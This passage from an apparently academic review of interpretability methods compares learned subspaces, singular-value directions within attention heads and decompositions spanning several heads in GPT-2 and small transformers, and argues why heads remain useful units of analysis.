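Such excesses are common. Distributed alignment search, the method that produced the learned directions in GPT-2, typically scores two to three times as high on the CausalGym benchmark as replacing the whole state does. Its usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it favours directions that combine what varies between inputs with what affects the output. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect the network itself produces.

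Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as their success exceeds this reference. Its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for replacing the whole residual stream at that point. A direction can also be misleading without exceeding the reference. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole state.

Saha and colleagues are less likely to get inflated effects, because they train their maps mainly on whether each block contains the answer, not on the damage its removal causes. They could test for dormant pathways by swapping a block's values between trials instead of setting them to zero, and comparing the result with that of swapping the whole state. They could also check whether the altered activities stay within the range the network normally produces.

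### Several directions inside one head

Subspaces can also be smaller than a head. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2's heads and feed-forward layers by singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each term in a QK matrix compares one feature of the current token with one feature of the token it may attend to, with strength $\sigma_k$. A head in this model has 64 terms. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied each term by a learned factor between 0 and 1. They trained the factors to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many terms as possible.

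On the "Mary and John" task, about 9% of the terms were enough to match the full model's answer in 77% of cases, though accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", about 3% of the terms were enough to match it in 86% of cases. The learned selection of terms imitated the model much better than a selection of the largest terms or a random one.

They then examined one of the name-mover heads and described three of its directions. One gives names positive scores, averaging 3.5, and words for actions negative scores, averaging −4.4. Another responds to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention. The third responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to later tokens.

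This is good evidence that a task uses only a small part of each head, but weaker evidence that the head has three functions. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in any matrix, even a random one. The three scores go into the same softmax, so they jointly determine one attention pattern. Two of them also respond to names. They could be parts of one job, such as finding a name and attending to the first token when there is none. Showing that the functions are separate would require removing each direction in turn and finding that each removal causes a different impairment.

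Ahmad and colleagues intervened on directions in the OV matrices. They replaced the values along gender-related directions with averages from prompts about the other gender, then amplified the result. With strong amplification, nearly all the pronouns flipped. This shows that the directions can control the choice of pronoun, but Ahmad and colleagues concede that each direction's causal role in normal operation remains unsettled.

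Their results also support the use of heads. The surviving terms were concentrated in the heads that earlier studies had linked to the "Mary and John" task, with almost none in heads outside the known circuit.

### One behaviour across several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues object to analysing heads for the opposite reason, that one unit of computation can span several heads. Their method also writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple terms, but the terms need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. A second network estimates which terms the model needs at each token. Training removes the other terms in many combinations, including those chosen to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the output.

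They applied it to the 24 weight matrices of their four-layer model, which has six heads per layer. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available terms remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. In the second layer, whose previous-token behaviour is spread over several heads, the query matrix had only 15 terms in use and the key matrix had 48.

The query term behind the previous-token behaviour was needed at 96.7% of tokens, and the paired term in the key matrix at 99.8%. The same query term interacts with a key term for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens to direct attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and another attends much further back. A single query term therefore contributes to two behaviours, each spread over most of the layer's heads.

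Other behaviours are less spread out. One query term responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and combines with key terms for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "there is". It acts mainly in one head and less in a second, with negligible weights in the other four.

The method itself favours wide terms, which span several heads. A query term reads from the residual stream along one direction but has a separate output for each head. The training penalty depends on the number of terms needed, so a term that covers six heads adds no more to it than a term confined to one head. If several heads read the same direction, describing them with one term lowers the penalty.

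Previous-token heads might share a direction because they all need a constant signal. This model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so if a head's queries and keys are constant across tokens before rotation, its attention scores depend only on the distance between tokens. All the heads can read the constant signal for this pattern from the same direction of the residual stream. The two terms are needed at nearly every token, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the heads may share an input without otherwise cooperating.

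The decomposition is also approximate. Keeping only the terms the method labels necessary raises the loss on new text from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which is as good as the original model was after about a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary terms that can change the output drastically, so some of those terms must matter more than the method estimates.

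### Reasons to keep heads as units

Heads remain useful because the architecture fixes them before anyone looks for a function. A researcher can test every head in a model and correct for the number of attempts. A model has infinitely many subspaces, however, and the one a search returns depends on the labels, the chosen number of dimensions, the training objective and the stopping rule. A learned subspace therefore needs controls that a head does not, such as testing it on new data, repeating the fit and comparing its effect with that of replacing the whole state.

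Removing a head also takes little compute, because nothing has to be fitted. But a linear map for a network of only 256 neurons has 65,536 entries to fit, and Saha and colleagues fit a new map for each pair of tasks.

Fixed units also let researchers check one study against another. Makelov and colleagues trusted their residual-stream direction largely because earlier work had identified the heads that write and read the signal. Ahmad and colleagues compared their directions with the same heads. Two research groups need only share the model to test the same head of GPT-2, but they also need to publish their maps to compare learned subspaces.

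This advantage is smaller between models because many middle-layer heads have no close match after retraining, as Bali and colleagues found. A subspace defined by a task could be easier to compare across models if researchers fit and test it the same way each time.
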